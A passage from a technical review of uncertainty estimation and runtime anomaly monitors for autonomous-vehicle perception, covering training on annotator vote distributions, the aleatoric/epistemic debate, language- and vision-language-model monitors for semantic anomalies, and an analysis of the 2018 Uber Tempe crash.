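| Shares of the votes | 86.9% | 0.39 | 0.019 |
| One random vote per round of training | 87.0% | 0.39 | 0.019 |

Training on the votes improved the correlation by about a third and reduced the calibration error by almost three quarters, without reducing accuracy. Mixup was the most accurate but was worse at indicating which photographs people disagreed about. A correlation of 0.39 still leaves a lot of the disagreement unexplained. Some of it may be unpredictable, since many of the photographs are clear and one or two careless votes can change their ranking by disagreement.

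*Distributions In, Distributions Out* found a similar gain on 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, selected to cover a wide range of disagreement. The experiment trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained vision model. The correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the votes rose from 0.35 to 0.49. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions are from the votes, fell from 0.60 to 0.41, and accuracy hardly changed. Across this dataset and two text datasets, the divergence fell by 32% on average.

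Collecting fifty votes per object would be expensive for road images, so results with fewer votes are important. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller numbers of annotators and found that training the network on one vote at a time then worked better than training it on the vote shares. With ten votes per photograph, cycling through the votes gave a loss of 0.54 against the full distribution of votes, compared with 0.58 for training on the shares. Cycling did better at every number of votes from five to fifty, although each comparison had only five runs. The new labels for KITTI and Cityscapes have at least eleven votes per object, which is within this range.

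Engineers could choose the wrong model if they relied on standard calibration error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares predictions with the votes of 100 annotators per item. Training on the votes gave an entropy correlation of 0.64, while five versions of label smoothing gave 0.45 to 0.49. Yet training on single labels gave the lowest standard calibration error, because this error is calculated against the majority vote. If 60% of annotators choose "person" for each picture in a group, the majority label is "person" every time, so a network that matches the votes by giving "person" a probability of 60% is scored as underconfident.

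Votes are also an imperfect substitute for P(c|x). Suppose 60% of people whose legs are hidden behind a parked car are standing beside their bicycle rather than riding it, and annotators know that standing is more likely. They may all vote "person", and a network trained on their votes would learn to give "person a probability close to 1. Asking annotators for a probability, or allowing the answer "can't tell", would reduce this problem. The experiments above used small photographs or text, and they measured how well probabilities match votes, not how many ambiguous pedestrians a monitor would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

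### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

A monitor that reports "ambiguous" or "unfamiliar" as the reason for its alarm needs two scores that respond to different things. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the two halves of the entropy formula, average entropy and mutual information, were too strongly correlated for this purpose. Their rank correlation on ImageNet was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods to which the formula applied. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

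Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet and networks have therefore trained on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formula. High correlations also occur outside photography. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models.

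*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this by showing that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two scores. For example, if there are two labels and one network gives "person" 100% while the other gives it 90%, the average entropy is 0.23 bits and the mutual information is 0.05 bits. The paper's result for two labels implies that the average entropy of two networks exceeds the mutual information whenever the sum of the two scores is above zero and below about 0.9 bits. In all these cases, a monitor would attribute most of the uncertainty to ambiguity, whatever the real cause.

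In an ensemble of N networks, the forbidden combinations lie only where the average entropy is below 1/N bits, so the problem is smaller for larger ensembles. It is worse for larger networks because they are more confident. In the team's experiments with networks of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest network.

The formula also assumes that networks that agree have learned enough. After only a few training steps, two networks may both answer roughly 50/50 for every picture. Their mutual information is then close to zero, so the formula attributes nearly all the uncertainty to ambiguity, even though more training would remove most of that uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the general point that the average entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain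 after unlimited data, and that this estimate can be far off.

#### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that better estimates wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers disagree about what aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean. They consider a model with only two hypotheses left, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between hypotheses, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of hypotheses still possible, it is nearly zero, because the rest have been ruled out. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how much of that data is near the input.

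"Irreducible" is also ambiguous. A model that can only draw straight lines will fit a curve with some error, however much data it has. Some researchers call that error aleatoric, and others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) take a middle position, that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes sense only relative to a chosen model. The person behind the parked car fits this view, because the next frame may remove uncertainty that a model limited to one frame cannot reduce.

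Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead, defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the action that looks best given the model's probabilities. For example, braking hard for a rider might have a loss of 1, failing to brake hard for a pedestrian a loss of 20, and the right response a loss of zero. With probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.45 for "rider", braking hard has an expected loss of 0.45 and not braking hard has an expected loss of 11, so the uncertainty is 0.45. An even split between "car" and "van" has an entropy of 1 bit, but the uncertainty is zero if the same action is right for both. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the losses.

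#### The case for keeping the distinction

The strongest reply is *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024), which shows that the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart using data with more than one independent label per input. Suppose a model gives every X-ray scan in a group a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell which. One label per scan can't distinguish these cases, because both produce half "yes" and half "no". If each scan has two independent labels, the labels differ on about half of the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

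Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if a model correctly predicts how the label probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same prediction, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average for those inputs. The estimate can still be wrong for a single picture. Some measures of uncertainty need only two labels per input and others need more, but the researchers acknowledge that some outcomes, such as a patient's later health, happen only once. The labels must also be independent draws from the true distribution, and annotators who share a habit of answering "person" violate this requirement.

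*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) is a theoretical response to Bickford Smith and colleagues, who treated uncertainty and evaluation separately. It derives both uncertainties, as well as the model's error against the real world, from a single expected risk. This derivation answers the complaint that the two estimates have no clear meaning, but it doesn't justify applying the entropy formula to an ordinary ensemble trained on one label per image.

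*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives experimental evidence for estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by separate mechanisms. Its ensemble's variance was higher for wrong predictions, while a learned ambiguity score followed the ambiguity of the data. The ambiguity score was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions, which the paper presents as evidence of separation. But one would expect more errors on ambiguous inputs, so this result could also mean that the score misses some of the ambiguity that matters to a monitor.

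The two sides disagree less in practice than their argument suggests. Kirchhof and colleagues agree that the terms remain useful if researchers define them and say what the estimates are for. They also describe systems where a familiarity check and a softmax check can each reject a prediction, as in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between a Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to annotators' disagreement, which is a strength in a detector meant only for unfamiliar inputs. Using two separate measurements therefore looks more promising than splitting one measurement with a formula.

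*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to decide. The same may be true for a car that has to act immediately.

### Object detectors and vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that receive one object per image. An object detector first has to find the object, and if it misses a half-hidden pedestrian, there are no probabilities from which to compute an entropy. Many detectors also score each class independently, so their scores don't add up to one and engineers have to rescale them before computing an entropy. In the closest recent test, Penquitt and colleagues (2026) compared six detectors with human votes and found that the more accurate detectors were no better at matching the votes. There appears to be no published test of a road-scene detector trained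 on such votes and then monitored for ambiguity.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can output a confidence in words or as a percentage. They could also describe both interpretations of an ambiguous image and what would decide between them. Kirchhof and colleagues consider this more informative for a human than a single number, but they think a calibrated number is better for an automated system such as a planner because it is easy to compare with a threshold.

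A model's stated confidence is probably unreliable. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 test of text-only models in which the best one, a version of GPT-3.5, recognized ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That model is long out of date, and there seems to be no later test of whether vision-language models state lower confidence on ambiguous road images.

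## Objects recognised correctly but misread in context

A car may brake for a stop sign on a billboard, or for traffic lights on the back of a truck, even though its detector has labelled them correctly. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to catch such semantic anomalies, because people easily make sense of these scenes and language models learn from a vast amount of human writing.

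### Why familiar objects pass both checks

Suppose a car follows a truck that carries inactive traffic lights, and the detector labels one of them "traffic light" with a probability of 0.98. If the other 0.02 goes to a single label, the entropy is 0.14 bits, well below the threshold of 0.5 bits in the earlier example. The object is a real traffic light, so a distance detector also measures its features as close to those of other traffic lights. More training data labelled in the usual way wouldn't change this. As Elhafsi and colleagues point out, common driving datasets such as BDD100K don't separate working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore, so even a network with perfect probabilities would be confident here.

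The unusual part is the relation between the objects. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, write this as a condition on pairs:

A = 1 if R(oᵢ, oⱼ) ∉ C for at least one pair of objects, and A = 0 otherwise

Traffic lights in a driving scene are not expected to be carried on trucks. A monitor that scores objects one at a time misses this mismatch because it never computes the relation between the light and the truck. A monitor that scores the whole frame might react to the rare combination, but only if its features record that the light is on the truck.

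Nobody can write out C in full, so the language model replaces a complete list. The definition also doesn't cover every case that researchers call a semantic anomaly. Brusnicki and colleagues include a car that mistook a full moon for a traffic light, but there the label itself was wrong.

### Reported cases on the road

Elhafsi and colleagues took their two main examples from Tesla cars. In one, a truck ahead was carrying traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of them flying towards the car. In the other, a car braked for a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard. Their sources are a news article and an online video.

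*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) collects twelve scenes in which automated vehicles failed, according to public reports. The table lists six of them. The last column applies this report's distinctions, which are not part of the collection.

| Scene | Reported effect | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance truck carrying inactive traffic lights | Car stopped too early | Contextual ambiguity |
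| Graphics resembling stop signs on the back of a truck | Car stopped in flowing traffic | Contextual ambiguity |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | Car stopped and did not follow the gestures | Contextual ambiguity |
| Red and yellow flags waving | Car took them for traffic lights | Wrong label |
| Train wagons at a level crossing | Car took them for buses | Wrong label |
| Pedestrian dummy behind a curtain of water | Car did not detect it | Missing information |

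The descriptions come from the researchers, not from crash investigators. For several other scenes, such as an advertisement with life-size cyclists on the back of a vehicle, the researchers write only that the picture could mislead a car. The collection is good evidence that cars misread context in more than one way, but it can't show how often this happens or how much harm it does.

### Describing the scene to a language model

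The monitor built by Elhafsi and colleagues runs twice a second and takes four steps:

1. OWL-ViT, an object detector that searches an image for any phrase it receives, looks for a long list of objects combined with phrases such as "near the road" or "on the bridge".
2. The monitor turns the matches into a list, for example "a truck carrying a traffic light".
3. It puts the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time. The prompt has four questions about each object: whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe or unpredictable manoeuvre.
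4. The language model answers the questions, then classifies each object and finally the whole scene as "normal" or "anomaly".

In the prompt's worked example, a cyclist on the sidewalk and a car on the road are normal, but a pedestrian with a bright green balloon is an anomaly because the vehicle might mistake the balloon for a green light.

The team tested the monitor on 69 hand-designed episodes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Twenty were ordinary, ten with stop signs and ten with traffic lights. Sixteen had a stop sign on a billboard or poster, eighteen had a truck carrying a traffic light, and fifteen had a strange object, such as an elephant or a boat, in the next lane. A simple rule-based planner obeyed every stop sign and traffic light that the car's perception reported. The team writes that every unusual scene made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of an intersection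 or on a freeway.

They compared the language model with two OOD detectors, with thresholds set so that 5% of observations in ordinary episodes would raise an alarm. One used the Mahalanobis distance. The other, SCOD, estimates the epistemic uncertainty of the object detector's predictions.

| | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards detected | 94% | 13% | 31% |
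| Traffic lights on trucks detected | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Strange objects detected | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| All anomalies detected | 92% | 30% | 48% |
| False alarms at ordinary traffic lights | 46% | 4% | 4% |
| False alarms, all normal observations | 22% | 7% | 21% |

The OOD detectors did best where the simulator made the anomalies easier to detect. The car's perception often failed to detect the truck model at all, so SCOD had a real perception error to find. The strange objects looked like cartoons, so they stood out. The billboards had no such clue, and both detectors missed most of them.

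The language model's 92% detection rate somewhat overstates its performance, because the team counted hits and false alarms differently. The team counted a detection if the monitor raised even one alarm while an object was in view, but it counted false alarms per observation. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would have a 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%, chance of raising at least one in five seconds (ten observations). Successive frames are alike, so real alarms tend to cluster, and chance would produce fewer detections than this in practice. The Mahalanobis detector had almost the same overall false-alarm rate but found only about half as many anomalies. The language model therefore probably did better than chance, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

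The monitor would raise too many false alarms to be usable on a road. At ordinary traffic lights, it raised a false alarm on 46% of observations, which at two observations per second is nearly one every second.

Most of the errors came from OWL-ViT's descriptions, not the language model's reasoning. When the team replaced those descriptions with perfect ones from the simulator, detection rose to 100% and false alarms fell to 8%, or 15% at ordinary traffic lights. OWL-ViT often described real stop signs as "image of a stop sign on a billboard", perhaps because the simulator's lighting made the background look flat. This mistake would be dangerous in a car that ignored any sign the monitor classified as a picture.

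#### Anomalies that look confusing but cause no failure

The team also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 episodes they added an object that resembled the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a purple head next to purple blocks, and in another 250 they added one that resembled neither. People had classed all of the first group as confusing and none of the second. The language model flagged 86% of the confusing objects and 16% of the neutral ones, which was much closer to human judgement than an autoencoder's 51% and 24%.

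The language model's alarms did not help predict whether the robot would fail. Among the episodes with a confusing object, the model raised an alarm in 113 of the 136 that failed (83%) and in 103 of the 114 that succeeded (90%). The robot's learned controller also failed in about 30% of episodes without any added object, often for no visible reason. People can misjudge what will confuse a robot, and the language model had no information about this controller beyond a short description of its task.

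### A fast check that triggers a slow one

A language model that reasons in text takes seconds to reply, and a drone or car keeps moving in the meantime. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) divide the work into two stages. The first only checks whether the scene is unusual. The second uses a large language model to decide whether the unusual thing matters, and the vehicle's planner ensures that the second stage has time to finish.

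For the first stage, a small language model converts descriptions of past, uneventful scenes into embeddings, which are vectors arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. During operation, the monitor computes the embedding e of the current description and compares it with each stored embedding eᵢ. In its simplest version the score is

s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. A scene whose closest stored match has a similarity of 0.97 scores −0.97. A stop sign on a billboard whose closest match has a similarity of 0.80 scores −0.80, so a threshold of −0.90 would separate the two. The engineers set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes pass when each is compared with the others.

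This monitor is a distance detector like those in earlier sections, applied to sentences instead of images. A stop sign on a billboard looks much like one on a pole, but "stop sign on a billboard" is an unusual phrase in a record of ordinary driving. Like other distance detectors, the monitor fails when the problem is already in its stored data. If the car's usual route passes that billboard every day, the phrase will be among the stored scenes and the billboard will count as normal.

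#### Keeping the alternatives open

The planner continuously calculates one path to the goal and several recovery paths, each ending somewhere safe. In the drone simulation, the goal was a landing site, and the recovery paths led to a parking lot and an open field. All the recovery paths are identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the large language model may need to reply. When the fast check raises an alarm, the drone starts along this shared stretch, usually slowing down. Once the reply arrives, the drone can still continue to its goal or turn towards the place the language model chose.

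Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will stay within its limits and reach the chosen recovery area in a fixed time, provided that a recovery path exists at the start and the language model replies within K steps. The proof doesn't cover whether the fast check detects the problem or whether the language model makes a sensible choice.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen area every time. A planner that kept recovery paths ready but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a recovery path only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the reply. On a small onboard computer, the team measured these average times:

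| Component | Seconds |
|---|---|
| OWL-ViT, to describe the scene | 0.025 |
| MPNet, small embedding model | 0.028 |
| Mistral, larger embedding model | 0.32 |
| Planner | 0.023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo over the network, reasoning in steps | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 over the network, reasoning in steps | 18.9 |

A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds and 262 metres in 18.9 seconds, so keeping a safe path open for that long is much harder for a car than for a drone that can hover. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the quicker model, was also less accurate. Given text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, it chose a fallback for 82% of dangerous anomalies and 28% of harmless ones, compared with 89% and 10% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably reason better, but a long reply still takes time.

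#### Results on the billboards and trucks

The team tested the fast check on the CARLA scenes from 2023 and compared it with language models that judged the scenes directly. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Monitor | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning in steps | Image | 89% | 10% |
| MPNet embeddings | Text | 69% | 5% |
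| Mistral embeddings | Text | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, new routes | Image | 99% | 57% |

Mistral's result is the best, but the simulator gave the two monitors with text embeddings perfect descriptions. The 2023 experiment showed how much that helps. MPNet, which can run with OWL-ViT about nineteen times a second, missed almost a third of the anomalies even with this advantage.

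The last two rows show the results without a description. CLIP worked well when its stored scenes came from the same routes as the test. When they came only from other routes, it raised an alarm on more than half of the normal observations, because a new street looks different even if it means nothing new to a driver. CLIP's embeddings mix appearance with meaning, so the monitor partly behaves like an ordinary OOD detector.

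### Checking the image without a separate description

Vision-language models can examine the image itself, so they can use details that a list of objects would leave out. SAVANT, developed by Brusnicki and colleagues, labels a single front-camera image "anomalous" or "normal" and gives a written reason. It first has the model describe four layers of the scene: the street, infrastructure such as signs and signals, movable objects, and the environment (weather and light). The model then receives the image again with all four descriptions, checks each layer and the connections between layers, and classifies the image.

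Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found 62% of the anomalies when asked only "Is this traffic scene anomalous?" With the full procedure and automatically optimized prompts, it found 90% and had an accuracy of 88%. Some of the gain came from making the model more likely to report a problem in general. Asking it to go through the four layers without writing separate descriptions raised detection to 94%, but accuracy was only 78%. Assuming half of the test images were normal, the false alarm rate was about 16% with the plain question, 38% with the four layers alone, and 14% with the full optimized procedure.

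The images came from CODA, a collection of unusual real road scenes. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the models tested, drafted a label for each of the 9,640 images. Two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of these labels, including the 1,020 in the main test set. People tend to accept a proposed label when they are unsure, as the Cityscapes votes showed, so the test may favour Gemini's interpretations in ambiguous scenes.

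Besides billboards and trucks, SAVANT's anomalies include damaged road surfaces and poor visibility, and 82% of them involve movable objects. The overall scores therefore don't measure how well the system handles pictures of signs.

### Training a fast model on a slow model's judgements

SAVANT with Gemini needs five queries and about 18 seconds per image. To get a faster monitor, Brusnicki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open seven-billion-parameter model, to detect anomalies directly. Before training, it found 48% of the anomalies and had an accuracy of 55%, little better than guessing. After training, it found 91% with an accuracy of 94%, and took 0.08 seconds per image. It outperformed Gemini, but its training labels were produced in the same way as the test labels.

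On a balanced test set, these scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Anomalies are much rarer on the road. If one frame in a thousand were anomalous, only about one alarm in 37 would be correct, and a car checking ten frames a second would get a false alarm roughly every three seconds.

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the vision-language model from the car. LSRE takes images from four cameras around the vehicle and returns "safe" or "unsafe". During training, a vision-language model labels every tenth frame. A small classifier learns to reproduce these labels from the internal state of a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The system can also run the world model 50 steps ahead and check whether the predicted states are unsafe.

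The team tested LSRE in CARLA on three situations with familiar objects and rules that are hard to program: emergency vehicles approaching from behind, construction zones, and stopped school buses. For each situation, they trained on many examples of one version and only ten clips of a second version that looked different. They compared LSRE with GPT-5-mini, which judged every frame.

| | LSRE | GPT-5-mini |
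|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, well-represented scenes | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe frames detected, well-represented scenes | 94.4% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy, scenes with ten training clips | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe frames detected, scenes with ten training clips | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Median time per decision | 0.009 s | 2.9 s |

LSRE was about 300 times faster than GPT-5-mini, partly because GPT-5-mini ran over a network. It also warned earlier, on average 3.3 seconds before a construction bottleneck, compared with 0.25 seconds for GPT-5-mini. LSRE found more of the unsafe frames in the well-represented scenes but was less accurate. Its early alarms may explain both results, since frames before the marked start of the danger count as safe and alarms on them count as errors.

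During 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, LSRE wrongly labelled 8.3% of frames unsafe. A filter with two thresholds reduced this to 1.0%. With the filter, the verdict changes to "unsafe" only when the safety score falls below the lower threshold, and returns to "safe" only when the score rises above the upper one. At ten frames a second, the remaining 1.0% is about 176 frames, although the filter probably groups them into fewer, longer alarms.

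LSRE gains this speed by giving up breadth. Language models were appealing because they might recognise a problem nobody had anticipated. LSRE learned only three situations, which its developers chose, and the tests give no evidence that it would react to a stop sign on a billboard.

### Comparing the scene with reference images

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* defines conditions with reference images instead of language. An engineer supplies images of a situation, such as a robot's empty gripper. The monitor measures how far the embedding of the current camera image is from that of the closest reference image, and the condition holds if the distance is below a threshold. Logical operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine conditions over time. In one example, the rule is that the gripper must always be empty, and the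 threshold is 0.409. Over four frames the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the robot breaks the rule in the fourth frame, when it grasps an object.

At each step, the monitor outputs "satisfied" or "violated", with a margin that shows how close the decision was. On three simulated manipulation tasks, its average F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two other monitors that use embeddings. On five recordings of real robots, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL. The Qwen2-VL model tested had only two billion parameters, so the gap is weak evidence about larger vision-language models. Engineers can set the threshold with a statistical method that limits missed events.

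None of these tests used road scenes. To catch the billboard this way, an engineer would need reference pictures of stop signs on billboards, and the embeddings of those pictures would have to differ clearly from those of real stop signs. In one of the five real recordings, different stages of the task had similar embeddings, and the monitor got the order of events wrong.

Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, use text as the reference instead of an image. Their monitor uses CLIP to measure how well a video frame matches a phrase such as "hazard on the road", then subtracts how well it matches "normal driving scene". The difference is a hazard score that changes over time. They tested it on about 200 videos of unexpected hazards, such as a deer crossing the road, and added ordinary footage so that about half the frames had no hazard. The score is quick to compute,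 but it doesn't show what the hazard is or where it is in the image.

### Weaknesses the monitors share

#### Words leave things out

A short description can create ambiguity where the image had none. Elhafsi and colleagues' language model raised an alarm over "a house on the sidewalk", which it interpreted as blocking the way rather than standing beside it. In the robot experiment, it did not flag a risk of confusing a "light brown" hat with an orange bowl, although the two colours looked similar. The monitor also can't reason about anything the description omits. If OWL-ViT reports a traffic light but not the truck underneath it, the language model receives a description of an ordinary scene.

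Better descriptions reduce this problem. When Gemini judged scenes from text alone, it found 40% of the anomalies using its own unstructured descriptions and 92% using descriptions organised by SAVANT's four layers.

#### Prompts that contain the answer

Loukas and colleagues tested four open language models on their twelve road cases, with OWL-ViT describing each picture. OWL-ViT can only find objects that match a phrase on its list, and the list included "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights" and "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". Someone had therefore identified the anomaly before the language model received the description. The test also had no normal scenes, so a monitor that always answered "anomaly" would have scored perfectly.

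Even with this help, the models' confidence varied widely. For the printed stop signs, the four "anomaly confidence" values were 95%, 90%, 45% and 14%. For the officer directing traffic, they were 85%, 82%, 10% and 5%. A monitor that applied a threshold to these numbers would behave very differently depending on the model.

Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the language model relied heavily on the examples they gave it and often copied the reasoning in them. Without examples, its answers were more inventive but less relevant and reliable. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* used the green balloon as an example of a false traffic signal, and this example is close to the failures in the test. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) still uses the same balloon in a prompt for GPT-4o. The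 prompt for the robot arm included an explicit instruction to flag anything similar to a block or bowl "just in case", which helps explain the many alarms in successful episodes.

#### Verdicts that change between frames

The 2023 monitor raised an alarm because "a building by the road" could block the car's view, but accepted the same description in other frames. It also failed to raise an alarm about a stop sign on a billboard, because an autonomous vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Changing only the order of the objects in these two prompts reversed both verdicts.

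Newer models may be steadier, but the newer systems still needed safeguards. Brusnicki and colleagues discard training examples in which the model's verdict contradicts its written reason. LSRE's filter makes the verdict more stable over time, but it can also prolong an initial mistake.

#### Errors in common with perception

Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether the monitors noticed errors by the car's object detector in ordinary scenes. SCOD caught 80% of the errors and raised false alarms on 46% of the correct observations. The language model caught 9% of the errors and raised false alarms on 42% of the correct observations, so it raised alarms less often when the detector was wrong than when it was right. The team concludes that engineers should use both types of monitor.

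A vision-language model that examines the image is more likely to detect a truck that the car's detector missed. But it is also trained on photographs, so a realistic poster could fool both. A small model trained on its outputs will tend to learn its mistakes too. No published study seems to have measured how often a vision-language monitor and the perception model it checks misread the same road scene.

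### One verdict where two meanings are possible

None of these monitors gives the planner two possible interpretations of a scene. SAVANT and the 2023 monitor classify the scene as normal or anomalous, LSRE classifies it as "safe" or "unsafe", and embedding temporal logic reports whether a rule holds. The models of Loukas and colleagues add a confidence, but it expresses how anomalous the scene is, not how likely each interpretation is. The two-stage system by Sinha and colleagues returns the most useful answer for a planner, either to continue or to take a particular recovery path. It keeps several manoeuvres available until the answer arrives, but that answer is a single choice.

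The written reasons can contain more than the verdict. The explanation of the green balloon covers both what it is and what the car might mistake it for. A similar explanation of the stop sign leaning against a fence could include the possibilities that it may be in force or waiting for collection. But the systems above don't convert these explanations into probabilities that a planner could use, and their tests score only the final verdict.

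This is a practical problem even for the billboard, which has only one sensible interpretation. If the car's standard response to an alarm is to brake, a correct alarm produces the same unnecessary stop as the original error. If the car instead continues as planned, the planner still has a stop sign on its list and will stop for it. To drive past, the planner would need the other interpretation, that the sign is a picture the car may ignore. For the sign against the fence, it would need both interpretations and an estimate of how likely each one is.

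## Comparing interpretations across time, sensors and modules

A self-driving car usually observes an object for several seconds, often with several sensors, so its software can compare interpretations of the object instead of relying on a single camera frame. Before a fatal crash in 2018, a test car's software produced conflicting interpretations of the same person for more than five seconds and made no use of the conflict.

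### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysed the car's recorded data, and the table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

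| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
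| 1.5 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The predicted path changed with the label because the software based it on the usual goal of each class and the object's earlier positions. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and it assigned no goal to "other". Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and usually treated the object as stationary at first. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted travel along the left lane. It did not predict in either case that the woman would cross the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label had no built-in goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

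The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the second was over, the software could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

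The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking system on, assuming ideal sensors and varying the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The system avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

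The software therefore had evidence of ambiguity for several seconds but no mechanism for using it. Each new label also erased the earlier positions that showed the woman crossing the road. A person with a clear view would have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle, so the changing labels don't prove that the scene itself was ambiguous. Keeping all the labels as a prediction set would not have been enough, because "vehicle, bicycle or other" leaves out "pedestrian". But under every label, the object was getting closer to the car's lane.

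After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for people who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version also labelled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping her earlier positions would have helped by itself.

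### Labels that change between frames

A simple monitor for changing labels takes four steps:

1. It matches each detected object with the same object in the previous frame.
2. It compares the two labels.
3. It counts the changes over a short period, such as two seconds.
4. It raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold.

Matching an object over time has to rely on its position and movement. If a new label makes the software treat the object as new, as in Uber's car, the monitor has no earlier label to compare it with.

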